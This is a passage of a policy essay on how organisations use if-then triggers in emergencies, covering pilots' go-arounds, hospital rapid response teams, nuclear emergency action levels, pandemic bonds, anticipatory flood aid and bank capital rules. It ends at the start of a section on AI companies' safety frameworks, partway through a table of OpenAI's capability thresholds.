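The UK also had Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make almost any regulation that an emergency urgently requires if existing law might be too slow or too weak. Parliament must return if it is away, and must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again.

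In March 2020 the UK government bypassed the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and introduced a new Coronavirus Bill, which became law six days later. The government imposed England's lockdown under a third law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed government business in the House of Commons, told MPs on 19 March that ministers had known of the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the 2004 Act.

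Rees-Mogg's argument that advance warning ruled out using the 2004 Act resembles the defence of the unused Katrina annex and has a similar flaw, since the Act covers emergencies that are "about to occur". His sounder argument was that ministers may use the Act only when other powers are insufficient, and they already had public health powers and time to pass a bill. He gave his reasons before the lockdown began, so the government considered the emergency powers and rejected them.

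The legal objection may have been sincere, but choosing the 1984 Act over the 2004 Act also spared ministers the strictest safeguards in emergency law. Under the 1984 Act they could impose the lockdown first and seek approval later. They made the regulations on 26 March, just after Parliament had left for Easter, and the Commons did not approve them until 4 May. Under the 2004 Act, MPs would have had to vote within about a week and then again on any renewal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, notes that ministers took pandemic decisions under secondary legislation without parliamentary scrutiny.

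The 2004 Act made its powers a last resort, a condition rarely met in a country with many other powers. If the Act does not cover a pandemic, it is unclear which emergencies it would cover. The UK Government's 2026 response to the Inquiry lists a recommendation to review whether the Act applies to future emergencies.

### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations may write unworkable plans for disasters they do not know how to control, mainly to persuade regulators and the public that they do. He calls these plans "fantasy documents". The planners often reason by comparison with a smaller or more familiar problem, and may come to believe the result.

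One of his main examples is the oil industry in Alaska. The companies that ran the oil terminal at Valdez had a plan for a 200,000-barrel spill in Prince William Sound. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef and spilled about 260,000 barrels. Under the plan, equipment was supposed to arrive within five hours, but the barge meant to carry it was out of service, and crews took more than twice as long.

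The barge was missing because of neglect, and its absence drew much of the criticism. Clarke argues that the plan would have failed even with a working barge. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1990 that crews had seldom recovered more than 10 to 15 per cent of the oil from a large spill. The industry knew how to clean up small spills in calm water, and its planners assumed that the same methods would work on a huge one if they had more equipment.

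Such a plan can do harm before anyone tries to use it, because it makes a danger look manageable. Britain's experience fits this. In 2019 an international index ranked the UK second for health security. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, misleading official assurances about preparedness contributed to the UK's slow response in early 2020.

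Clarke's label is easy to apply to any plan that failed, so it needs a check that does not depend on hindsight, such as whether anyone has ever made the central step work on a similar scale. Oil recovery failed that check years before 1989, and cleaning up most of a huge spill was close to impossible. Credit Suisse's bail-in is harder to classify, because no country had resolved a bank of its global importance. It was a gamble rather than a fantasy, because FINMA had real bonds to convert, a draft order and foreign regulators ready to cooperate, but nobody knew whether depositors would trust the bank on Monday.

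### What planning leaves behind

A common reply to Clarke is that planning can help even when nobody follows the plan. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf studied New York City's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks destroyed the city's emergency operations centre, but within days staff had built a replacement on a Hudson River pier, where they had been due to hold a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. They improvised, but the people involved knew one another and the use of the site had already been arranged.

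The Swiss takeover supports the reply too. The government could create the liquidity backstop in a day because officials had been drafting one for months. The Financial Stability Board also credits earlier resolution planning with making it easier to value the bank and keep its operations running. In Britain, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill after an exercise in 2016, and the government later based much of the Coronavirus Act on it.

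But people can improvise only from what they have prepared. The bill helped ministers legislate quickly but gave them no guidance on when to impose a lockdown, because nobody had planned one. Oil crews in Alaska could not overcome the limits of their equipment by improvising. The reply is therefore strongest for plans with parts that work, and weak for documents written to reassure.

Governments can also write triggers after an emergency has begun. In May 2020 the Welsh Government published a set of indicators that it called "circuit breakers". Ministers would still have to decide whether to bring restrictions back, but this time they had agreed in advance which levels should prompt that decision. By October the indicators had passed those levels, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this was an integral part of the advice to impose a second lockdown.

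## How often people act on clear thresholds

Welsh officials used their "circuit breakers" in 2020 and the Secretary of Homeland Security did not use his catastrophe plan in 2005, but a handful of emergencies are too few to tell which outcome is more typical. Large disasters are rare, and investigators mostly study the ones that went badly. Airline pilots, hospital nurses and nuclear plant operators face thresholds repeatedly, so researchers can count how often these workers follow the rule. Measured rates range from about 3 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

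### Unstable approaches

An airliner coming in to land must be on a stable approach by a fixed height above the airport. This means it has the right flight path, speed, engine thrust and rate of descent, its wheels and flaps are set, and the crew has finished its checks. The usual heights are 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather, according to *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. If the approach isn't stable at that height, the crew must go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. Most airlines also require a go-around if the approach becomes unstable lower down.

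Flight crews are supposed to abandon the landing and go around when an approach is unstable, and this trigger is about as clear as one can be. The thresholds are numerical, the readings are on the instrument panel, and the two pilots watching them have full authority to act. Yet *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, put compliance at only about 3 per cent. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, so in 10,000 approaches about 400 crews should go around and about 12 do.

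The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a later joint study by American government and industry, also found that 3 per cent of unstable approaches in flight records from 2015 to 2018 led to a go-around. Crews began roughly 23 per cent of go-arounds because their approach was unstable, fewer than the 30 per cent they began on an instruction from air traffic control.

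The true compliance rate may be even lower. Most airlines require a go-around if any criterion is out of range, but Blajev and Curtis report that many monitoring programmes count an approach as unstable only if two or more are. Those programmes miss the mildest cases, in which crews are probably least likely to go around.

Some crews have a good reason to land, but the accepted exceptions are too narrow to account for 97 per cent of cases. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a safety notice to airlines, allows a captain to continue if a specific hazard, such as an aircraft fault, makes going around more dangerous than landing. Under the notice, a busy airport is not a sufficient reason.

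### What pilots gave as their reasons

Blajev and Curtis drew on an anonymous survey of 2,340 pilots. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of these pilots to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable landing. The two groups were therefore unlikely to differ much in temperament or training, so differences in their answers should mostly reflect the two kinds of event.

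| Average answer | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I agree with my company's policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| My experience influenced the decision (1–4) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| Company pressure to land influenced it (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Commercial pressure, such as connections, influenced it (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
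| We made the right decision (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Apart from judgements made in hindsight, pilots who landed differed most from those who went around in how dangerous the situation seemed to them. Pilots who landed had generally concluded that they could manage the instability, so they had replaced the airline's threshold with their own estimate of the risk. They felt little pressure from the company. Few expected to be punished for going around, since only 4 to 7 per cent of these pilots said that their company reprimanded people for it, while about half said that it reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach.

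Whether the two pilots talked about going around also mattered. Only 46 per cent of pilots who recalled landing after an unstable approach said the crew had discussed it. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots who described going around remembered someone prompting them to, compared with 13 per cent of those who had landed.

The pilots were recalling events that had happened, on average, about three years earlier. They have a reason to remember the approach in a way that justifies their decision, as manageable if they landed safely or as dangerous if they went around. The regret in the last row is harder to explain as self-justification, because it reflects badly on the pilots who reported it.

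### Whether the threshold is too strict

Many pilots think the criteria require go-arounds even from safe approaches. Pilots surveyed about when they would go around by their own standards wanted the aircraft on its proper path by about 800 feet, but thought they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500. The Foundation's older guidance encouraged this view by allowing an aircraft circling to land to level its wings as late as 300 feet. Pilots could reasonably wonder why 1,000 feet was essential on a straight approach.

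Going around is also risky, and crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Under the cost-loss rule, a crew should go around only if landing is riskier, which may not be the case for a slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway. Blajev and Curtis therefore proposed dropping criteria that flag very low-risk approaches and allowing crews some guided judgement, agreed before the descent.

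The strictness of the threshold explains only part of the problem, though. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that crews went around from 16 per cent of the approaches it classed as egregiously unstable, even though a more lenient threshold would still have required a go-around in many of these cases. In the survey, pilots recalling an unstable landing agreed with their company's policy almost exactly as much as pilots recalling a go-around, so objections to the policy do not explain why similar pilots followed it on some occasions and not others.

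A better explanation is that pilots learn from experience that breaking the rule rarely causes harm. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that continuing an unstable approach makes a later adverse event, usually a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. If the chance were one in 100,000 after a stable approach (an invented figure) and one in 1,000 after an unstable one, a pilot who landed from ten unstable approaches a year would have one such event per century, on average. That pilot could break the rule for a whole career and see only evidence that breaking it is safe, which is why the Authority calls the practice "insidious".

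The airline could correct that impression, because it has data on thousands of flights. In a companion survey of 128 managers, 91 per cent said that their company analysed its flight data. But only 42 per cent estimated their own company's compliance, and their average estimate was 34 per cent, more than ten times the industry's rate. Managers who gave realistic figures were more worried and less likely to have the power to make changes.

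A couple of airlines told the Foundation, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100 per cent. These claims are weak evidence because the data behind them are unpublished, but the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between airlines, which it could not explain. If the claims are true, neither the manoeuvre nor the threshold prevents high compliance.

Blajev and Curtis thought automatic warnings of an unstable approach might help more than any other measure, because a warning does not depend on one pilot's willingness to challenge another. Where airlines cannot install these warnings, Blajev and Curtis recommended that the monitoring pilot announce on every approach whether it is stable. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence can mean that the approach is stable, that nobody noticed a problem, or that a junior pilot was afraid to mention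 it.

### Calls for help on hospital wards

Hospital patients often deteriorate for hours before their hearts stop, while nurses record the signs. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid response team, or medical emergency team, of staff trained in intensive care. Anyone on the ward may call it when a patient meets a written criterion. In the best-known trial, the criteria included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, or a breathing rate below 5 or above 36. Staff could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the criteria.

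*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But over six months, their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000, compared with 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

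One likely reason is that staff often did not use the trigger. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30 per cent. This figure leaves out patients who met the criteria but recovered on the ward, some of them perhaps because someone called in time, so it is not a compliance rate for everyone who met the criteria. Still, the warning proved correct for the patients who went to intensive care, and staff missed or passed over the chance to call the team for most of them.

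A later analysis of the same trial, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, found fewer serious events where a larger share of the calls came before a cardiac arrest or death. This fits the idea that the team works when people call it, but part of the link comes from how the share is calculated. A hospital with 10 early calls and 10 calls for cardiac arrests has an early share of 50 per cent. If better nursing prevents five of the arrests, the share rises to 67 per cent without any extra early calls.

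Shearer and colleagues (2012) surveyed the wards of an Australian hospital group and found that 42 per cent of patients who met the criteria did not get the required response. In most of these cases the staff knew that the patient qualified and were worried, so ignorance of the criteria explains little of the failure. In interviews, they gave mainly social reasons. Some thought that they could manage the patient themselves, much as the pilots did, and others followed the custom of asking the patient's own doctors first. A nurse who calls the team also bypasses colleagues she has to keep working with.

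Hospitals have tried to solve this with software that reads patients' records and alerts staff. Its effect seems to depend on who receives the alert, a problem that also arises with alarms that monitor AI systems. In a trial with about 20,000 patients in St. Louis, published in 2013, Bailey and colleagues sent alerts to the senior nurse on the ward. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not fall. The alerts prompted ward staff to look at a patient, but the staff still had to make the same decision as before.

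The American health system Kaiser Permanente instead sent its alerts to nurses outside the hospital. They reviewed each case and telephoned the hospital's rapid response nurse, who had to assess the patient. Escobar and colleagues (2020) compared patients who reached the alert level in 19 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted the system. After adjusting for other differences, they found that deaths within 30 days were about 16 per cent lower with the system. The hospitals adopted it at different times and not at random, so other improvements may have contributed. But the outside nurse removed an obstacle Shearer and colleagues had identified, because the ward nurse no longer had to decide whether to bypass a colleague to summon help.

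### Plans people make for themselves

Psychological evidence on triggers is much more encouraging. In a typical experiment, everyone has the same goal, such as exercising more, and half the participants also write a plan in the form "If situation X arises, then I will do Y." A participant might write that if she gets home from work on Monday, she will put on her running shoes before she sits down. She decides once, and the situation is then meant to remind her to act.

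Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans in a 2006 meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. Later reviews of particular habits have found smaller effects. Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2013) put the effect on physical activity at 0.31, which would place the typical planner ahead of about 62 per cent of people without a plan. In 2024, Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom reviewed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when people were strongly motivated and had rehearsed them.

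An organisation's trigger differs from the runner's plan in ways that make the same result less likely. The runner chose the goal, wrote the plan, notices the situation and acts on it herself, whereas airlines write the stability criteria and pilots have to apply them, even though they may think them too strict. Her plan mainly protects her against forgetting and distraction, but most of the ward staff in Shearer's study had recognised the threshold and were already worried. She also needs nobody's agreement to act, while a go-around or an emergency call may mean contradicting a superior.

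In laboratory experiments by Frank Wieber, Lukas Thürmer and Gollwitzer, small groups with a shared if-then plan were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing project. But those groups had no hierarchy and nothing of their own at stake. The finding on rehearsal is the most likely to carry over to organisations, because they can make staff practise a response whatever the staff think of the rule.

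### The 15-minute limit at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants use both rehearsal and a deadline. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as predetermined, site-specific, observable triggers. Each trigger places the plant in one of four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency or general emergency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* explains that staff at the Hatch plant in Georgia, for example, must declare an unusual event if the plant loses outside power to essential circuits for more than 15 minutes.

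Under NRC rules, staff at a nuclear plant have 15 minutes to classify the event and declare an emergency once instruments show that the plant may have passed an emergency action level. They then have another 15 minutes to notify the state and county. They may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the fault and avoid the declaration.

Each nuclear plant reports to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the share of its emergency classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public over the past two years that were both correct and on time. A plant can expect extra inspections if its share falls below 90 per cent, but nearly all plants stay above that level.

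Most of those opportunities come from drills, so the figure is weaker evidence about emergencies than it seems. Drill writers make sure the scenario crosses a threshold, the staff know someone is scoring them, and a declaration alarms no one. Airline crews also perform well in simulators, but the 3 per cent comes from real flights with passengers on board.

In the real accident that led to the present system, operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency. Just after 4:00 in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a control-room lamp, but the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00, when radiation alarms were sounding, and a general emergency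 at 7:24, by which time the core was badly damaged.

The operators were late mainly because they did not know what kind of accident they were having. Like the operations team in the Ahr valley, they believed the situation was under control. Action levels based on instrument readings partly solve this problem, because staff can declare an emergency when a reading passes a limit without first working out why it did. Action levels would not help a crew that distrusts its instruments, and at Three Mile Island the operators explained away several correct readings.

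Drill figures may overstate how well nuclear plants perform, but their system has features that cockpits and hospital wards usually lack. It sets a deadline for declaring an emergency, so delay can be recorded as a failure. A shift manager who waits another ten minutes at minute 14 will miss the deadline, while a nurse who waits that long to see whether a patient's blood pressure recovers has broken no explicit limit. Declaring an emergency is also a smaller step than acting on it. The shift manager says which emergency class the plant is in, and state officials decide whether anyone has to leave home, so he can declare without being sure that an evacuation is worthwhile. A pilot who admits that an approach is unstable has to give up the landing immediately.

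The easiest difference for other organisations to copy could be that someone outside the control room counts the declarations staff missed as well as those they made. Airlines already record the data needed for this. Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, but 37 per cent of the managers they surveyed did not agree that they debriefed every crew that broke the rule. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses did something similar for hospital patients in real time.

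Nobody has tested these features separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The trigger for a general emergency, the most serious level, has also never had a real test under the present rules, because no American plant has declared a general emergency since Three Mile Island.

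## Triggers that take effect without a decision

Pilots and nurses often recognise that a situation meets a threshold but don't act. An automatic trigger removes the step at which they hesitate. But sirens wired to the river town's gauge respond only to the gauge, so they sound even when the river is about to fall and stay silent in a flood the gauge doesn't register.

### Misses, false activations and basis risk

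An automatic trigger can fail to take effect when the harm comes (a miss) or take effect when no harm comes (a false activation). Both errors can result from basis risk, the insurers' term for the gap between the indicator and the harm it stands for. The table shows ten invented seasons in the river town, where an evacuation starts automatically when the river reaches 5.0 metres and the water enters the lower streets at 6.0 metres.

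| Season | Highest reading | Evacuation | Homes flooded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 m | No | 0 | Correct |
| 2 | 5.2 m | Yes | 0 | False activation |
| 3 | 4.1 m | No | 0 | Correct |
| 4 | 6.3 m | Yes | 180 | Correct |
| 5 | 3.7 m | No | 120 (cloudburst over the town) | Miss |
| 6 | 3.6 m | No | 0 | Correct |
| 7 | 5.6 m | Yes | 0 | False activation |
| 8 | 6.8 m | Yes | 260 | Correct |
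| 9 | 4.6 m | No | 0 | Correct |
| 10 | 4.9 m | No | 40 (stream that joins below the bridge) | Miss |

The trigger missed two of the four floods, and two of its four activations were false. A threshold of 6.0 metres would prevent both false activations but leave no time for the buses. A threshold of 4.9 metres would catch the flood in season 10 without adding a false activation. To catch the flood in season 5, the council would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 metres, and the town would then evacuate in nine seasons out of ten, five times unnecessarily. No threshold on the river gauge deals well with a cloudburst, so for that the town needs a rain gauge or a mayor who watches the weather and is willing to act on what she sees.

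### Insurance against pandemics

The 2014 Ebola epidemic showed how slowly money reaches poor countries during an outbreak. The World Bank responded in 2016 with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which had two parts. A steering body led by donor governments approved each payment from the cash window. The insurance window, which opened in July 2017, was supposed to pay by rule. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, and they would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions. Insurance companies took on similar risks through contracts called swaps. At the launch, the World Bank (2017) promised that payment would depend on deaths, the speed of spread and whether the disease crossed borders, all based on public World Health Organization (WHO) data.

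Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. A partial payout from pandemic bonds, a form of insurance, required 250 confirmed deaths, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Ebola deaths near pandemic bond trigger*. By December the outbreak had passed the level for paying $28.5 million, or 30 per cent of a $95 million class of bonds, according to Artemis, a news site that covers this kind of insurance. But the disease also had to kill at least 20 people in a second country, and deaths had to grow at a minimum rate. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline counted three confirmed infections in a neighbouring country, all traced back to Congo. The insurance never paid for the outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people.

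The trigger worked as designed, since the insurance was meant for large outbreaks in several countries. The cash window covered smaller ones, and it paid $61.4 million for two Congolese Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). So Congo got help from the part of the facility that required a vote, not from the automatic part. The border condition is also a drawback for any disease that can still be contained, because money is most useful before the disease reaches a second country.

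For a coronavirus, the insurance paid only if the outbreak met all of these conditions:

1. At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
2. It had caused at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank finance.
3. At least two countries had each had 20 or more deaths.
4. Confirmed cases made up more than 20 per cent of all reported cases.
5. Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR Worldwide, an independent risk-modelling firm.

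The insurance could not pay until 12 weeks after the start of COVID-19, which the World Bank dated to 31 December 2019, so no payment was possible before late March, however fast the virus spread. Artemis reported that the pandemic met this condition on 23 March and far exceeded the conditions on cases and deaths. The remaining condition was growth. AIR needed data from the following week to calculate each week's growth, and then took three days to report. On 14 April, Euromoney wrote that the growth condition was still unmet. Two days later, AIR completed a report showing that growth had first been fast enough on 31 March.

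The insurance then paid the maximum for a coronavirus, $195.84 million. The money came from all of a $150 million class of bonds and swaps and a sixth of another class worth $275 million. The rule set the total but not the recipients, so on 27 April the steering body divided the money among 64 countries. They had received all of it by 30 September.

The WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January, after disagreement within his committee had delayed the decision by a week. The automatic trigger took effect eleven weeks later. Its designers had written a delay into the rule that was longer than the one caused by the committee's disagreement.

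The World Bank defends the timing by pointing out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 per cent of the world's total, when the outbreak met the last condition. By that measure, the money did arrive early in their epidemics. But reported cases depend on testing, so a trigger based on them will tend to pay later in countries with fewer laboratories.

Donors got back more than the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums, but the World Bank let the insurance lapse when the bonds and swaps matured on 15 July 2020. The Bank gave no reason in its fact sheet. It had been looking for experts to model a second version in April 2019, so it apparently changed its mind later. The price of pandemic insurance during a pandemic and complaints about the slow payout may have contributed.

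### Paying before the flood

Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster. In anticipatory action, they agree on a forecast threshold, decide what each agency will do, and set the money aside beforehand. The shared definition in ReliefWeb's *Guidance* (2025) allows either fixed thresholds or agreed decision rules, so not every scheme is automatic. A false activation wastes less than an unnecessary evacuation because poor families can use cash even if no flood comes. Under the cost-loss rule, agencies can therefore act on forecasts that give a lower probability of disaster.

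In July 2020 the United Nations tried a two-stage trigger of this kind along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The readiness stage required a forecast, ten days ahead, that the river was more likely than not to exceed a one-in-five-year flow for three days running. Forecasts met that threshold on 4 July, and the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) began telephoning households to check their details. The activation stage required a five-day forecast that the water level would cross a threshold 0.85 metres above the government's danger mark. It took effect on 11 July.

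WFP sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. A year earlier, the UN's emergency cash had arrived 100 days after the peak. People still had to do much of the work after the trigger took effect. The Center for Global Development notes that verifying so many households delayed payment by a couple of days.

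In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) evaluated the payments. WFP paid only through bKash, one of 16 mobile-money services, so families on the same aid lists without a working bKash account received nothing. The researchers could not run a randomised trial in an emergency, so they used these families as the comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, interviewers telephoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for the cash and 2,235 that it had excluded.

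| Outcome | Excluded households | Difference for selected households |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate three meals the previous day | 80% | +4 percentage points |
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 percentage points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 percentage points |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| Adult diet, borrowing, money from relatives | – | No clear difference |

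In a smaller survey that December, 29 per cent of excluded households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. Selected households were 62 per cent less likely to report this.

The sum was modest and so were the gains. The comparison is credible but imperfect, because respondents in selected households had slightly more schooling. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the gains in welfare remained, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

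The main comparison is between early cash and no cash, so it cannot show whether the same money would have helped less a month later. The case for paying early is that the benefits appeared before the usual aid would have arrived. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60 per cent of excluded households said they had received a warning.

### A typhoon below the wind threshold

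A large river suits this kind of trigger because its level is closely related to the harm and forecasters can predict it well. Typhoons are harder because they kill with both wind and water. In its *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, set aside up to $6 million for three eastern regions. The readiness threshold was a storm with winds that could exceed 177 kilometres an hour. The activation threshold was based on the number of houses a model predicted the storm would destroy, which also depended on wind speed.

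Typhoon Kalmaegi crossed the central Philippines in early November 2025 with winds of up to 148 kilometres an hour, according to *Philippines, Viet Nam* (2025), a bulletin from ECHO, the European Commission's humanitarian service. Those winds were well below the readiness threshold. OCHA's *Philippines* reported on 20 November that the typhoon had caused severe flooding and left 253 people dead and 119 missing. Nearly all of the $6 million was still available for the next storm a few days later, so the fund almost certainly paid nothing for Kalmaegi.

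That storm, Fung-wong, was the kind the framework was designed for. ReliefWeb's *Typhoon Fung-Wong* (2025) records that forecasters expected winds of 195 kilometres an hour and that OCHA activated the framework on 6 November. The money was released within two minutes of activation, under an "observational" trigger that OCHA had added after reviewing the storms of 2024. This trigger covers super typhoons that do not meet the main thresholds in time, and the agencies must agree before using it. According to the World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan*, however, the damage model had met the main activation threshold. Because the agencies' accounts differ on which trigger applied, the release seems to have been less automatic than its speed suggests.

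WFP also paid cash to 210,000 people in provinces outside the framework's three regions, using separate money from Germany. The agencies had agreed to these payments on their own judgement, since the framework did not cover those provinces.

In an interview with the United Nations, Hanna Paulose of OCHA contrasted 213 deaths after Kalmaegi (OCHA later reported a higher count) with 33 after Fung-wong. She argued that far more people would have died without the actions that followed the trigger. The comparison is too weak to support that claim, because officials evacuated more than 1.5 million people before Fung-wong and the two storms took different paths.

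The Red Cross has had similar trouble with simpler protocols in other countries. The international Red Cross federation's *Pilot phase Review* (IFRC, 2025) found that national societies had activated five of them by June 2025. In two cases the hazard did not arrive, and in two of the other three the activation came much later than planned. Five cases are too few to estimate how often either problem occurs.

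Pakistan's protocol covered the Kabul River basin. During the 2025 monsoon, cloudbursts caused flash floods outside the chosen areas, and the river never reached the threshold. The thresholds in a newer protocol for other rivers were met on 29 and 31 August, but the federation had not given that protocol final approval, so its fund could not pay and German donors paid instead.

Khan (2026) reports in *Anticipatory action in the 2025 Pakistan floods* that 1,037 people died during the season and about 15,000 received cash in advance. Khan, who helped coordinate the anticipatory action, found that agencies had used different triggers for the same flood. The IFRC review recommends clarifying when staff may activate a protocol whose formal threshold has not been reached, and who has the authority to do so.

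### Bank capital as a late signal

US law has limited bank supervisors' discretion since 1991. Under a system called prompt corrective action, supervisors must impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls through set levels. Capital is the value of what the bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. At the lowest level, supervisors must normally appoint a receiver or conservator to take over the bank within 90 days. The trigger is not fully automatic, because a person still signs the order, but the supervisor may not simply wait.

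Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the results of corrective action for low capital after more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Its report, *Bank Regulation* (2011), found that every bank that went through corrective action and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to their size, these banks cost the fund about as much as failed banks that had never gone through it.

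That comparison leaves out banks that recovered. Supervisors told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and a bank that raises money to stay above a threshold will not appear among the failures. Still, the system was supposed to limit losses when banks failed, and the evidence that it did so is poor.

GAO's explanation is that capital usually falls only after trouble with loans, earnings or management, and by then the bank may be beyond saving. For example, a hypothetical bank has assets of 100, including bonds worth 50, and owes depositors 90, so its capital is 10. Interest rates rise, and the market value of the bonds falls to 40. Accounting rules let the bank keep the bonds on its books at 50 if it intends to hold them until they mature, so its reported capital is still 10. Then depositors leave, the bank has to sell the bonds for 40, and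 the loss of 10 wipes out its capital.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO, and both failed in March 2023. GAO put the estimated cost to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion. Credit Suisse also met its capital requirements while its customers were leaving.

Supervisors' discretion did no better than the capital trigger. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed in the earlier crisis had been on a supervisor's watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it only in the final days before the bank failed. GAO therefore recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on indicators other than capital, after its tests showed that asset quality and liquidity helped predict failure. The regulators considered the idea but had not adopted it by April 2023, according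 to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

### Where the discretion goes

With an automatic trigger, people make the judgements earlier, when they choose the indicator and decide whose data will count. OCHA's planners chose wind rather than rain, and the designers of the pandemic bonds required deaths in a second country before paying out. Stricter conditions make a payout less likely, which makes the insurance cheaper for donors and safer for investors, but countries that need the money don't get it if their emergency fails to meet the conditions.

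People can also interfere with a trigger through the data it relies on. In Colombia, a Red Cross protocol for people fleeing armed conflict relies partly on official documents, such as the minutes of a local justice committee. The IFRC reports that the influence of armed groups sometimes delays or suppresses those documents. If the threshold depends on a missing document, this can prevent the Red Cross from acting without anyone having to persuade it not to.

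Better indicators may also require supervisors to use judgement again. After the 2023 bank failures, GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. The first two are fairly easy to measure, but a supervisor who has to certify that a bank is poorly managed faces much the same awkward decision as before.

Even so, defenders of automatic triggers can regard the move as an improvement. Designers choose an indicator in calm conditions, before anyone knows which town will flood, and outsiders can check the choice against past disasters. An official who decides during the disaster has her own career at stake and may leave no record of her reasons. A fixed rule also lets a government include the money in its plans. When Hurricane Melissa crossed Jamaica in 2025, modelled losses automatically triggered the country's policy with CCRIF,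 a regional disaster insurer. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports a payout of $70.8 million, and CCRIF says Jamaica could be sure of funds within three days.

The reply is persuasive when the indicator tracks the harm closely and someone revises it after a miss. OCHA changed its triggers after one bad season, but American bank regulators kept theirs for twelve years after GAO's warning.

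An automatic trigger that misses an emergency also does less damage if it sets only a minimum response and people remain free to do more. WFP did so in the northern Philippines, as did German donors in Pakistan. American bank supervisors always had the power to act before capital fell but used it inconsistently.

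## How AI companies write if-then commitments

AI companies make if-then commitments in documents called safety frameworks. In each commitment, a company names a dangerous ability that its models might acquire and promises precautions if they do. Designers of flood and typhoon triggers can check a threshold against past disasters, but AI companies cannot, because the disasters they fear have not happened and no instrument measures how much help a new model could give someone who wanted to cause one.

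### One threshold from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High and a Critical level for each of the three kinds of AI ability the company tracks. The levels concern harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat without human help |
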